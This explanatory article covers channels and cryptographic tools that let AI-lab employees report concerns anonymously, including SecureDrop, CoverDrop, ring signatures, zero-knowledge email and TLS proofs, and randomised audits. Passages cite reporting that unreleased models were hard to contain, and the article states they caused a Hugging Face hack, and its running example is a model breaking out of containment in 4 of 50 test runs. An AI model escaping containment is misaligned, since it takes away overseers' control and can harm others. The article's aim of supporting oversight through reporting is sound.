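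A lawyer normally needs to know who the client is, for example to make sure the firm doesn't already represent the lab. The lawyer can then vouch for the client to everyone else. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, relies on this arrangement. Anyone who reports anonymously and wants a reward must have a lawyer, who verifies their identity. The SEC doesn't need the name until it is about to pay.

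Similarly, the evaluator's lawyer could check her staff badge, tell a regulator that the client is a current employee who works on evaluations, and pass questions back and forth. The regulator would have to trust the lawyer's word, but only the lawyer would know her name. Demand for this kind of help seems to be high. GIJN reports that most people who approached Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and can match their reports with those of colleagues, wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. The vast majority of its new clients wanted to stay anonymous.

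A reporting channel doesn't help named or anonymous reporters if nobody has time to read their tips. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, while critics estimate that 30 to 50 people sift them. That is roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. An officer with that workload has good reason to prefer a tip whose sender will answer a question the next day.

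### More than two dozen unnamed sources

Mills names none of the "more than two dozen sources" behind her Axios report of 24 November 2026 on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. She presumably knows who they are, as reporters normally do, which would make the sources confidential rather than anonymous.

Mills could count her sources only if she could tell them apart. If Axios had received 24 messages through an anonymous channel, one person could have sent them all. Readers have to trust that Mills confirmed her sources were different people.

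Readers can't check much else. Mills doesn't say how many sources came from each company, and some who described the debates were outside both. She also doesn't say which models were hard to contain, in which tests, or how often containment failed. According to the report, "many employees" no longer believe the models can be released safely, but accounts from two dozen people can't show how common that view is at companies with thousands of staff.

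Some evidence doesn't depend on the sources. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, which shows that at least some of them have escaped control. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes having more powerful models than it has released. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said the company may hold models back and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The replies were an obvious place to deny the story if it were wrong, though they don't confirm it.

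The lack of detail also protects the sources. The report doesn't point to any single file, so a company that searched its messages for the same concerns would probably find that hundreds of people had discussed them.

### Do anonymous reports hold up?

Famous cases can't show who has to know a reporter's name for a claim to be checked. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American support group. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Four of the whistleblowers sought anonymity and all four got it, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it.

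Two failures in four cases give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93%. The sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show whether anonymous reports fail more often. Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits but still recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform, because anonymity makes retaliation less likely.

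In the case studies, half the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to somebody outside. A person who gives her name in the first report can't take it back when she later reports elsewhere, so a company channel that accepts anonymous reports also protects people who eventually go outside.

The best figures on how reports turn out come from company hotlines. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotline software, so it has an interest in showing that hotlines work. The median share of investigated reports that proved at least partly correct, across organisations, was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. The gap has barely changed since 2023.

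These rates leave out reports that an organisation closed for lack of information. Suppose a company receives 100 named and 100 anonymous reports and closes 10 of the named ones and 30 of the anonymous ones for that reason. At NAVEX's rates, it would confirm 45 of the named reports and about 24 of the anonymous ones. If anonymous reports more often lack detail, as seems likely, the gap across all reports received is wider than 50% against 34%.

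On the other hand, anonymous and named reports are often about different subjects. Only 8% of data privacy reports were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74% of all data privacy reports. For discrimination, 40% were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 32% of all reports. If there were 100 reports on each subject, and anonymous and named reports were equally reliable within each subject, investigators would confirm 57% of the named reports and 39% of the anonymous ones, because a larger share of the anonymous reports would be about discrimination, which is harder to prove. Such differences could account for much of the gap.

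Some of the rest may arise because investigators often can't question anonymous reporters. In the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters logged back in to follow up on their report, so investigators could not question the other 69%. NAVEX found that the confirmation rate for anonymous reports rose slightly in the same year that follow-ups rose from 26% to 31%, which is weak evidence for this explanation.

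A typical company found about one in three of the anonymous hotline reports it could investigate to be at least partly correct, so anonymous reports can be useful. But most hotline reports are about matters such as workplace conduct, and the company itself judges whether they are correct. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often an anonymous warning about an AI model would prove right.

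### Four channels compared

An AI-lab employee already has several channels that use some of dissidents' techniques. SecureDrop lets newsrooms receive documents. CoverDrop, which the Guardian calls Secure Messaging, hides messages to journalists among the traffic of the newspaper's app. Third Opinion puts general questions to independent experts, and the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool sends reports to a regulator.

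| Channel | What it borrows from dissident tools | Who learns the name | What a court order or a compromised recipient could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | Tor onion services and Tails | Nobody, unless the source tells the newsroom | Stored messages in encrypted form; on a hacked server, new messages as they arrive |
| CoverDrop | Layers of encryption, but not Tor | Usually the journalist, in time | Which phones sent real messages, or a journalist's conversations |
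| Third Opinion | Tor onion services | Nobody | Recent questions and the type of employer |
| AI Office tool | An anonymous inbox; Tor only if the reporter uses it | Nobody, or a few officials if she gives it | Reports, documents, messages and any names in them |

### SecureDrop

A source opens a newsroom's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser, uploads a message or document, and receives a random codename. She uses this codename to log in again and read replies. The journalists see her under a different codename. Staff copy the encrypted files to a computer that never connects to the internet and decrypt them there. According to the Tor Project's *SecureDrop* page, more than 60 major news organisations use the system.

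SecureDrop's developers wanted to stop investigators from bypassing journalists. The Tow Center's *Legal Protections of SecureDrop* explains that none of the leak cases under President Obama required a reporter to testify. In one of them, prosecutors dropped their subpoena to the reporter James Risen and convicted his source with electronic records. SecureDrop's documentation adds that the US government obtained the records of twenty Associated Press phone lines without the AP's knowledge. Phone and email companies may hand over such records before a newsroom can object.

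A SecureDrop server is on the newsroom's own premises, so a court order has to go to the newsroom, which can contest it. If the newsroom loses, it has little to hand over, because the server doesn't log the source's browser or network address and keeps the time of only her most recent message. A talk by its developers, *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025), describes the aim as minimising the identifying information that journalists see, because they can't reveal a name they don't know.

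A hacked server is more dangerous than a seized one. SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version of the software, explains that an attacker who controls the running server could read codenames and new messages as they arrive. Tor would still hide the source's network address. Anyone who finds a source's codename on paper can log in as her and read any replies she hasn't deleted. The developers also assume that the newsroom wants to protect its sources and will resist demands to identify them, which no software can guarantee.

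SecureDrop is slow, because staff carry files between computers by hand. Journalists told Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues that an exchange takes about a day, which makes a long series of questions tedious. Newsrooms sometimes use it just to move files safely. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, describes a ProPublica reporter who was already emailing a source and told them to send a large set of documents through SecureDrop, so the tool wasn't keeping the source anonymous to the reporter.

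Using Tor can also make a source stand out, as it did at Harvard. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues imagine a leak that must have come from one of 67 civil servants. If the security service can watch their connections and only one of them used Tor, it has a suspect without reading any messages.

### Decoy messages in a news app

CoverDrop addresses this problem by making every user of an ordinary news app look like a possible source. The Guardian first deployed it in April 2025. Hugenroth and colleagues describe how it works:

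1. Every copy of the app regularly sends the Guardian an encrypted message of a fixed size. Almost all of these messages are dummies.
2. When a reader writes to a journalist, the app sends the real message in place of the next dummy. It encrypts the message once for the journalist and again for a server called the CoverNode.
3. The CoverNode, which stands in the Guardian's own offices, removes the outer layer of encryption and discards the dummies. It shuffles the real messages, adds new dummies to bring the batch up to a fixed size, and publishes it.
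4. Each journalist's app downloads every batch and tries to decrypt every message in it. This works only for messages addressed to that journalist. Replies travel back in the same way.

Somebody monitoring the network traffic from a reader's phone sees the same pattern whether or not she has written to anyone. If the evaluator used the app on the office Wi-Fi, the lab could at most tell that she reads the Guardian. Shuffling the messages delays them, but text messages don't need to arrive immediately.

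CoverDrop handles only the first stage of contact. A message usually has room for a little over 800 characters, which is enough for a journalist to ask which version of the model the lab tested. Messages can't include attachments, so a source with documents has to send them another way, such as through SecureDrop.

The system also hides whether the reader has used it. Every installation creates an encrypted file of the same size on the phone, whether or not she ever sends a message. Someone who seizes the phone but doesn't have her passphrase can't tell from the file whether she has sent one. This doesn't protect her against spyware that records the screen, or against anyone who secretly copies the file at two different times and compares the copies.

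A source has to trust the Guardian more with CoverDrop than with SecureDrop. Her phone connects to the newspaper's systems without Tor, and the CoverNode can tell real messages from dummies. An attacker who had recorded the traffic and obtained the CoverNode's keys could work out which phones had sent real messages, but would also need the journalist's key to read them. A court order against the cloud companies that carry the traffic would yield only encrypted messages, but the Guardian holds the keys.

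The 2022 design addressed this by running the CoverNode inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't easily inspect. As of June 2025, the deployed version didn't yet do this, although Hugenroth and colleagues planned to add it. To limit the damage from a stolen key, journalists' apps generate a new message encryption key every day and delete each one after two weeks, so a thief can't use a current key to decrypt traffic recorded months ago. Only a passphrase protects the conversations saved on a journalist's laptop, which may include the source's name.

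### Asking without reporting

AIWI's Third Opinion service avoids the problem of verification, because nobody has to believe the person asking a question. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion* page, she submits her question through Tor and gets a code for logging back in. She doesn't give her name, but she does give the type of organisation she works for, which AIWI needs to find independent experts.

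AIWI illustrates this with a made-up employee called Tom, whose lab doesn't publish its model evaluations. He asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" In an anonymous call, AIWI's staff help him turn this into a general question about what labs should consider when deciding whether to publish. The experts see only the final wording, and Tom gets their answers about three weeks later. He can then judge for himself whether his lab falls short.

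A hacker or a court could obtain questions AIWI still has on its server, but not a name it never collected. AIWI deletes a conversation after 21 days without activity. It also advises people to avoid work computers, use a public network they don't often visit, and have an AI model on their own machine rewrite the question to remove their writing style. On a call, AIWI's staff can hear the person's voice, and AIWI warns that it can't guarantee anyone's anonymity.

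The evaluator's question can still identify her. "How worrying is it if a model escapes in 4 of 50 runs?" would identify her file to anyone at her lab who saw it. AIWI tells people to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague reading the question could guess who asked it. She could instead ask what escape rate in testing should stop a release.

### The EU AI Office's tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. A reporter can attach documents anonymously. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, she can also answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving her name, so officials can ask, for example, which version of the model the lab tested.

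AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) states that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. A reporter doesn't need definite proof of a violation and can work outside the EU, so an evaluator in California could use the channel. The AI Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven days and to report on the results within three months, or six at most.

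The tool borrows less from dissidents' anonymity tools than the other three channels do. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives an ordinary web address for it on integrityline.app rather than an onion service, so a reporter connects through Tor only if she chooses to. The inbox also stores whatever she sends, so a breach could expose her documents and answers even if she never gave her name.

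A reporter who gives her name has to rely on the AI Office to keep it confidential. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, thinks the rules look promising but says it can't verify how well they work in practice. The evaluator could rely less on those rules by leaving out her name, opening the page in Tor Browser on her own laptop, and logging in every few days to check for questions.

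## Can someone prove they work at a lab without giving a name?

Cryptography lets an employee show that she belongs to a group, such as the staff of an AI lab, without showing which member she is. Choosing the group is the hard part, because belonging to a large one proves little about what she knows, while a small one gives the lab a short list of suspects. Most of the available tools also depend on email accounts or websites whose operators keep logs.

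### Ring signatures

A signer makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the AI-lab evaluator signed her message to a journalist this way, he would know that she wrote it, but he would also know her name. If she sent it unsigned over Tor, he would have no reason to believe that she works at the lab.

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) proposed the *ring signature*, which proves that one member of a named group signed a message without showing which. In the paper's example, a cabinet minister wants to leak a story about the prime minister to a journalist. He lists the public keys of all the ministers, signs with his own secret key, and sends the result through an anonymising service. The journalist can check that a minister signed it and can publish the signature to convince readers. Neither the journalist nor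 a judge who orders him to hand over everything he has can work out which minister it was.

The scheme uses functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In RSA, a widely used signature system, a public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the function is f(x) = xᵉ mod n (the remainder after dividing xᵉ by n). Anyone can compute f(x) from x, but only the holder of the secret key can get from f(x) back to x. Each member's n is different, so Rivest and colleagues extend the functions to work on numbers of the same length. Below, g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the extended functions of three employees, and the evaluator is the second. To sign a message, she takes these steps:

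1. She computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of the message and uses it as the key for an ordinary encryption function E, whose reverse is D.
2. She picks a random starting number v.
3. For each colleague she picks a random x and applies the colleague's public function, which gives y₁ = g₁(x₁) and y₃ = g₃(x₃).
4. She finds the one value of y₂ that satisfies the *ring equation*, E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v, where ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. Working forwards from v gives her a = E(y₁ ⊕ v). Working backwards from v gives y₂ = a ⊕ D(D(v) ⊕ y₃).
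5. She uses her secret key to find the x₂ for which g₂(x₂) = y₂.
6. She sends the message with the three public keys, v, x₁, x₂ and x₃.

The journalist applies each public function to its x, computes the fingerprint of the message, and checks that the chain of encryptions starting at v ends at v again, which makes the closed loop called the "ring". Someone without any of the secret keys can pick all the x values but one, but can't reverse the last function to find the value that closes the loop.

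The signature doesn't reveal who signed, because the signer's x looks as random as everyone else's. For a given message and v, every solution of the ring equation is equally likely, whoever signed. The lab therefore couldn't identify her from the signature even with unlimited computing power or a copy of every employee's secret key.

Rivest and colleagues first tried combining all the y values with ⊕, without the chain of encryptions. They found that an outsider could forge such a signature once the ring had more members than each y value had bits. With the 2,048-bit RSA keys common today, each y value would have about 2,200 bits, so with this first scheme an outsider could forge a signature from a ring of 3,000 employees.

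A ring signature takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, plus one or two multiplications for each of the other members. It has to list every member, so its size grows with the ring. With 2,048-bit keys, a signature would take up about 1.6 megabytes for a ring of 3,000 and about 6 kilobytes for a ring of 12.

### Nobody has to agree, but everybody needs a key

The evaluator needs only her colleagues' public keys, not their permission or help. *Ring Signatures* (Bender, Katz and Morselli, 2005) points out that the members of a ring don't need to know about each other, and that the signer decides how much anonymity she wants. Her colleagues may find this unpleasant, because they become suspects over a message they have never seen. In the basic scheme, they can't use the signature to prove that they didn't sign.

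Rivest and colleagues describe a variant that lets the signer later clear a colleague or prove her own authorship. She generates the other members' x values from secret seeds instead of picking them at random, and can reveal a seed to show that the values it produced were not computed with a secret key. If the lab found the seeds on her laptop, though, it could prove that she was the source.

The main obstacle today is that lab staff have no suitable set of public keys, meaning lasting keys that outsiders can connect to real people. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*, a post by a developer who once wrote a ring-signature app, finds only one real use of the technique, in the cryptocurrency Monero. A tool called Nostringer makes ring signatures from the keys that people already have on Nostr, a decentralised social network. But nobody has formally audited the tool's security, and the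 developer doesn't expect many Anthropic or OpenAI employees to join Nostr.

A comment on the post suggests using the keys of Signal accounts, since many lab employees may already use Signal. A journalist with enough of their contact details could then check the signature, but readers couldn't. The journalist would need special software to see the keys and would have to confirm that every account in the ring belonged to an employee.

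The post also includes a demonstration message signed by either its author or Edward Snowden. Based on the signature alone, each is equally likely to have signed it, but any reader can guess that it wasn't Snowden. A ring signature doesn't reveal which member of the group signed, but the lab can still use any evidence it already has.

### Group signatures and anonymous credentials

In a *group signature* scheme, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991, a manager gives each member a key. Outsiders can't tell which member signed a message, but the manager can. Rivest and colleagues rejected this scheme for their example of a cabinet minister because the prime minister might control the manager. At a lab, the manager would presumably be the employer, whom the evaluator most wants to hide from.

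*Anonymous credentials* avoid that problem. An issuer signs a statement such as "this person works on evaluations", and the holder later proves she has a signed statement without showing the signature. In a well-designed system, even the issuer can't tell which holder made a given proof. The proof can stay short no matter how many people hold credentials.

The issuer still decides who gets a credential and what is in it. A lab could refuse to take part, cancel credentials after a leak, or issue ones so specific that only three people hold each kind. An outside issuer, such as a lawyer or a support organisation, would be safer for the evaluator, but it would have to check her job first and so would probably learn her name.

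Employers may still have a reason to issue credentials for their own reporting channels. *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU law requires such channels to keep the reporter's identity confidential and to accept reports only from people entitled to make them. An anonymous credential could in principle meet both requirements.

### Proofs from signed email

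An employee may be able to avoid an issuer by using a signature her employer already makes. Most mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM, which lets the recipient's server check that an email from an address at the lab came through the lab's server. The signature covers headers, such as the sender's address, and a fingerprint of the text. The lab publishes the public key in the internet's directory of domain names.

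Forwarding such an email to a journalist would reveal the sender's name. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes software that proves a user has an email with a valid signature from a particular domain, and proves what text in that email matches a chosen pattern. If the pattern selected only what comes after the @ sign in the sender's address, the journalist would see the lab's domain, while the name, the subject and the text would stay on the evaluator's computer.

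The pattern has to be strict, because otherwise an outsider could get the lab to send him an email containing a fake "From" line and pass that line off as the real header. Londhe and colleagues therefore make the software prove that the selected text is in the right field. They also show that if two emails have the same revealed part, nobody can tell which one a proof came from. On a MacBook Pro, making a proof took 4 to 33 seconds, depending on the email's length and the proof system.

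The evaluator can also choose to reveal some or all of the signing time, which DKIM signatures often include as a ten-digit count of seconds. Revealing all ten digits would let the lab find the email in its log. Revealing only the first four would place the email within a period of about 12 days, which is enough to show that somebody at the lab sent it recently.

Londhe and colleagues assume that the mail servers at both ends are honest. In the evaluator's case, one of them belongs to the lab, which creates several problems:

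- The lab's server handles the whole email and may keep a copy.
- The lab holds the signing key, so it could fabricate an email from any employee, for instance to feed a journalist a false story.
- A recipient of an old email can make the same proof as its sender. A rejected job applicant could use his rejection letter to "prove" that he works in the lab's recruitment team.
- Domains typically change their keys every 6 to 24 months. If a lab published its old secret keys, as some researchers have proposed, anyone could forge old emails and the signatures would prove nothing.

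The evaluator can rule out the job applicant by sending a new email that contains a code chosen by the journalist, but the lab then has a record of an email with an odd code in it. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes an attempt to disguise the code as a grocery list. ASML, a research group at Harvard, worked with the nonprofit Psst on a system that generates a unique list, which the employee sends from her work address. A server then checks the signature and the list. The email looks harmless to anyone browsing the mail log, but if the lab learned which address receives the lists, it could search for everyone who had written to it. An ordinary email also shows the server its sender's address, so the employee has to trust whoever runs the server not to keep it.

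A journalist who receives five proofs from the same lab may also want to know that they come from five people. Systems can check this by attaching a *nullifier* to each proof, a code computed from the email. The same email always gives the same code, so nobody can use an email twice. But Londhe and colleagues warn that a mail server with a copy of the email may also be able to compute the code and identify the person behind the proof.

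The app StealthNote uses Google sign-in instead of email. When someone signs in to a website with a Google account, Google issues a signed token that contains the person's name, email address and company domain. Lisa A. (2025) explains in *StealthNote* that the app puts a fingerprint of the user's message into the token. The user's browser then makes a zero-knowledge proof that reveals the fingerprint and the domain but not the name or address. Anyone can check the proof, and the post is shown as coming from an anonymous employee of that company.

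StealthNote hides the author from readers, but Google still issues the token to a particular account. Since the token contains the message's fingerprint, Google could presumably match a published post to the account that made it. A lab that manages its staff's Google accounts may also be able to see who signed in to StealthNote, which would identify the author if only one person had.

### Proofs from websites

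The evaluator might also have a web page that shows where she works, such as a payslip on a staff portal or a LinkedIn profile with a confirmed work address. A screenshot of the page is easy to fake. A recording of the encrypted connection is too, because TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, gives the browser and the website the same keys. She could use them to encrypt any text and claim it came from the site.

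*TLS-based proofs* prevent this by keeping part of the browser's key from its owner. *VET Your Agent* (2025) outlines how it works:

1. The evaluator opens a connection to the website together with a second party, the notary. Each holds part of the browser's side of the key, so neither can complete the connection alone.
2. They exchange data with the website. Only she can read it.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the encrypted record, which prevents her from changing it afterwards.
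4. She reveals only the parts she chooses, such as the line with her employer's name. The journalist checks them against the notary's signature.

The proof doesn't require the website's cooperation. According to TLSNotary (2026), a project that develops software for such proofs, the site receives what looks like a normal request from a regular user and can't detect the notary. But the site can still log the visit. If the evaluator used the lab's own payslip portal, the lab would know who had logged in around the time of the proof, so LinkedIn would be safer.

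ASML and Psst built a browser extension that uses TLSNotary to confirm that a LinkedIn account lists a verified work address, without collecting the user's name. The proof shows that the user has or once had the address, so they may have left the lab. The journalist has to trust that LinkedIn checked the address properly and that the notary didn't help the user fake the proof. The journalist's newspaper can run its own notary to avoid relying on an outside one, and the user should then connect to it through Tor.

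Other designs are faster. In *proxy mode*, the notary passes the encrypted traffic along instead of sharing the key. This is about ten times as fast on real connections but requires more trust. TLSNotary recommends the slower mode when the stakes are high or the person making the proof might cheat. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives the same advice, and adds that both modes are best suited to simple statements, such as someone's age. A statement that an account lists an address at the lab is about as simple. A third design runs the connection inside secure hardware, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

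ASML and Psst also built a prototype that checks whether someone is using a company's network. It disguises the connection as a visit to an unrelated website, so the company shouldn't notice that it leads to Psst. A visitor using the network could also pass this check, and the disguise wouldn't help on a work laptop that records what its user does.

### What is usable in 2026

| Method | What the journalist learns | What others can log | State of the software |
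|---|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | Holder of one of the listed keys signed | Nothing, if the keys are already public | Established in Monero; Nostringer is unaudited |
| Zero-knowledge email proof | Sender's domain and any text revealed | Lab's mail server handles the whole email | Working open-source tools |
| StealthNote | Company domain and the message | Google, and perhaps the lab, can see the sign-in | Public app |
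| TLS-based proof | Chosen parts of a web page | Website sees an ordinary visit | Several systems in production; TLSNotary is in beta |
| ASML and Psst's tools | Link to a company's email or network | Lab's mail server sees the grocery list | Live demo of the email check; prototype of the network check |

Most of these tools are still in development. *πCreds* (2026) counts several TLS-based systems in production, but they mostly serve other purposes, such as payments. TLSNotary announced its first beta on 14 November 2026, according to its list of posts. PSE's *TLSNotary* roadmap shows that the Ethereum Foundation team behind the software had planned a production-ready version for the second half of the year. The team has paused work on supporting TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, so the software works only with websites that still accept version 1.2.

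The LinkedIn proof is probably the best of these for the evaluator, if she confirmed her work address there long before she had anything to report. It leaves no new record at the lab. But a journalist who has never used such software may find it easier to trust a lawyer who has seen her badge.

### Can cryptography replace the anonymous channel?

All these methods prove membership, but the evaluator still needs a way to deliver the proof without being seen. Rivest and colleagues' minister uses an anonymising service, and the evaluator would use Tor. Both depend on server operators who don't pool what they know. *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels* (Agrikola, Couteau and Maier, 2022) examines whether a whistleblower could do without such operators.

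The model is a public conversation in which everyone can see who posts what. One participant is secretly the whistleblower, and the others are chatting without knowing that anything else is going on. The whistleblower hides pieces of a message in her posts. Anyone can later extract the message from the whole conversation, but no one can tell who put it there. Because random data can be disguised as ordinary chat, the model treats the innocent posts as random strings.

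A protocol in this model has to deliver the message reliably and hide the sender. A simple attempt with two possible senders and a one-bit message shows how these aims conflict. The whistleblower posts the bit she wants to send, and the other person posts a random one. The reader accepts the bit if the two match, which happens half the time, and otherwise guesses, so he is right 75% of the time. But an investigator who knows the message can identify the sender whenever the bits differ and has to guess only when they match, so he is also right 75% of the time.

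Agrikola and colleagues proved that no protocol can be both almost perfectly reliable and almost perfectly anonymous, however many innocent people take part and however many rounds of conversation they use (within the usual limits on computing time). Roughly, the investigator replaces one person's last post with random data and checks whether the message is still readable. Replacing an innocent person's post changes nothing, because it was already random, but replacing the whistleblower's should make the message slightly harder to recover. If it doesn't, her last post was unnecessary, and the investigator can test the one before it. At least one of her posts must matter, because she can't send a message without posting.

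Agrikola and colleagues also found that a weaker form of protection may be possible. In their protocol, each of the whistleblower's posts makes the correct message slightly more likely to come out, so removing one changes very little. With c rounds, the participants' work is proportional to c, while the investigator needs work proportional to about c² to identify the sender with any confidence. For 1,000 rounds, the participants do on the order of a thousand steps and the investigator a million, which an AI lab could easily run.

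The protocol also requires *ideal obfuscation*, a way to scramble a program so completely that people can run it but learn nothing else from its code. Researchers have only candidate substitutes for it, and Agrikola and colleagues call their study "purely theoretical". In *Lower Bounds on Anonymous Whistleblowing* (2023), Quach, Tyner and Wichs proved that no such protocol offers meaningful anonymity against an investigator who can use much more computing time than the participants. They also proved that even against a weaker investigator, the protection can't be much better than Agrikola and colleagues achieved.

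The evaluator therefore can't replace Tor with cleverly worded posts in the lab's chat channels. She has to trust somebody outside the conversation, such as the volunteers who run Tor's relays.

### A ring of 3,000 or a ring of 12

Suppose every employee of the lab had a public key, 60 of them had opened the file with the 50-run test, and 12 of those had also attended the meeting about the results. The evaluator could choose any of these groups as her ring.

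| Ring | What the signature would show | Members who had opened the file | Suspects left after the lab checks its access log |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 staff | She works at the lab | 60 (2%) | 60 |
| The 60 who opened the file | She could have read the results | 60 (100%) | 60 |
| The 12 at the meeting | She could have read the results and heard managers discuss them | 12 (100%) | 12 |

A ring signature from a group of 3,000 employees proves only that the signer works at the lab, and she could be a receptionist who had heard a rumour. Limiting the ring to 12 people who were in a position to know shows that she was one of them, but it also narrows the lab's suspects to those 12 if the lab sees the signature.

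The table also shows that the large ring protects her less than it seems to. A message that mentions 4 escapes in 50 runs already narrows the suspects to the 60 people who opened the file, however large the ring is. If she also quotes the meeting, the suspects narrow to the 12 who attended, and using the small ring exposes her only slightly more. The ring should be the same size as the group the message already points to, because a larger ring makes her less believable and a smaller one makes her easier to identify.

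A small ring has another weakness. The journalist can check that one of 12 keys signed, but he has only her word that their owners attended the meeting. Asking the lab for the attendance list would give her away. She would do better to choose a group that outsiders can verify. For example, if the lab's published safety report named 40 people who had worked on the evaluations, a ring of those 40 would show that she had relevant expertise, and the journalist wouldn't need to ask the lab.

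She can also make the signature convincing only to the journalist by including him in the ring. Rivest and colleagues point out that he could then have made the signature himself. He knows he didn't, so it convinces him that one of the 12 did. If the lab later obtained the signature, it would prove nothing, because the journalist could have made it. But the lab would still see the 12 names, which might be enough to start an internal investigation.

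### What a proof of membership is good for

A proof that the evaluator works at the lab shows only that someone controls an employee's key or account, which that person may have stolen. It doesn't show that the evaluator's claim is true.

It also doesn't show that a document is complete. Suppose a manager emailed the test results to the evaluator, and the evaluator used a zero-knowledge proof to reveal only the line "the model broke out in 4 of 50 runs". The journalist could be sure that the lab's server had signed an email containing those words, but he couldn't see whether the next line said "this was the early version, since fixed". The proof also can't hide what the revealed words give away, such as which file they came from or who tends to write that way.

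Even so, filtering out impostors can help a recipient who has too many tips. Suppose a regulator receives 200 anonymous reports about AI labs, 20 from employees and 180 from outsiders, and that one in four of the employees' reports is worth investigating but only one in 100 of the others. Without proofs of employment, the regulator would find about 7 good reports among 200, or 3%. If every employee included a proof and the regulator read those reports first, it would find 5 good ones among 20, or 25%. It would still have to read the rest eventually, because some insiders can't or won't use the software, and the outsiders may include former contractors who know a great deal.

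A regulator also doesn't need to be certain before it asks a question. Proof that the report came from one of the lab's evaluators could justify asking which version of the model the lab had tested. The lab's records would then settle the matter, so the regulator wouldn't have to rely on the evaluator's credibility.

One proof can also cover a whole conversation. The evaluator could create a new key pair under a pseudonym, include the public key in the message she signs with the ring, and sign each later message with the new private key. The journalist could then ask whether the test used an early version of the model, and check that the answer came from whoever holds the private key matching the public key in the original message.

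## Can an outside body act on a report without exposing who made it?

A regulator or outside auditor can hide that a report led it to inspect a company only if reports have little influence on which companies it inspects, or if it would have inspected that company anyway. This works best for problems that many employees report, and does much less for someone who alone knows about an urgent danger.

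Suppose the AI-lab evaluator uses Tor at home to send a regulator an anonymous report about the 50-run test. The lab has no record of her message. A week later, inspectors arrive for the first time in a year, and managers conclude that somebody has reported something. When the inspectors ask for the results of the 50-run test, the lab can get a list of suspects from its access log.

The regulator exposed the whistleblower by choosing which company to inspect and what to ask for there. Most of the research concerns the choice of company.

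### Guessing from the list of audits

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, treat the inspected company as the adversary. In their model, an auditor receives confidential reports about several companies and picks one company to audit at each step, for example every month. The company knows how the auditor chooses and sees every audit, including those of its competitors. It also knows about every other report and only has to work out whether one more exists. A method that is safe against this adversary is also safe against a real company, which would know less. It also protects an employee whom the company would immediately suspect, because the company can't tell whether there was a report.

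The auditor's defence is to choose partly at random, so that some audits happen without any report. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. Here the data are a single report, and the observer sees the list of audits. Richter and Kusner require that for every set A of possible lists,

P(list is in A, with the report) ≤ P(list is in A, without it) + δ.

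Under (0, δ)-differential privacy, one report can make any pattern of audits more likely by at most δ. If δ = 0.1, that limit is 10 percentage points. The zero is the value of a second parameter, ε, which, if positive, would also let the probabilities differ by a factor of up to e^ε.

This limits how well the lab can guess. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the evaluator filed a report, so a blind guess is right half the time. It then looks at the list of audits and answers yes or no. Let t be the probability that it answers yes if she did report, and f the probability that it answers yes if she didn't. It is right with probability

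½t + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(t − f).

The lists that make the lab answer yes form one of the sets A above, so t − f can't exceed δ, and the lab gains at most δ/2 over its blind guess. With δ = 0.1, it is right at most 55% of the time. If the lab starts out more certain, the list helps less. A lab that thinks there is a 10% chance of a report can answer no and be right 90% of the time, and the list can raise that to at most 91%.

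The limit applies to a single report. If the evaluator files k reports, the lab's possible gain rises to kδ/2. With δ = 0.1, five reports could let the lab guess correctly 75% of the time, and after ten the guarantee no longer rules out certainty. To keep the gain to five percentage points for someone who files up to five reports, the auditor would need δ = 0.02.

The definition is also weak enough that a scheme could satisfy it at δ = 0.1 while exposing one reporter in ten outright and leaving no trace of the other nine. The two randomised methods that Richter and Kusner compare don't expose anyone outright, because under both, every list of audits could also have arisen without the report.

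### Randomised response

An auditor that always picked the company with the most reports would not protect whistleblowers. Suppose there are five companies and no reports, and the auditor breaks the tie at random, so each company has a 20% chance of an audit. A single report about one company raises its chance to 100%, so δ would have to be at least 0.8.

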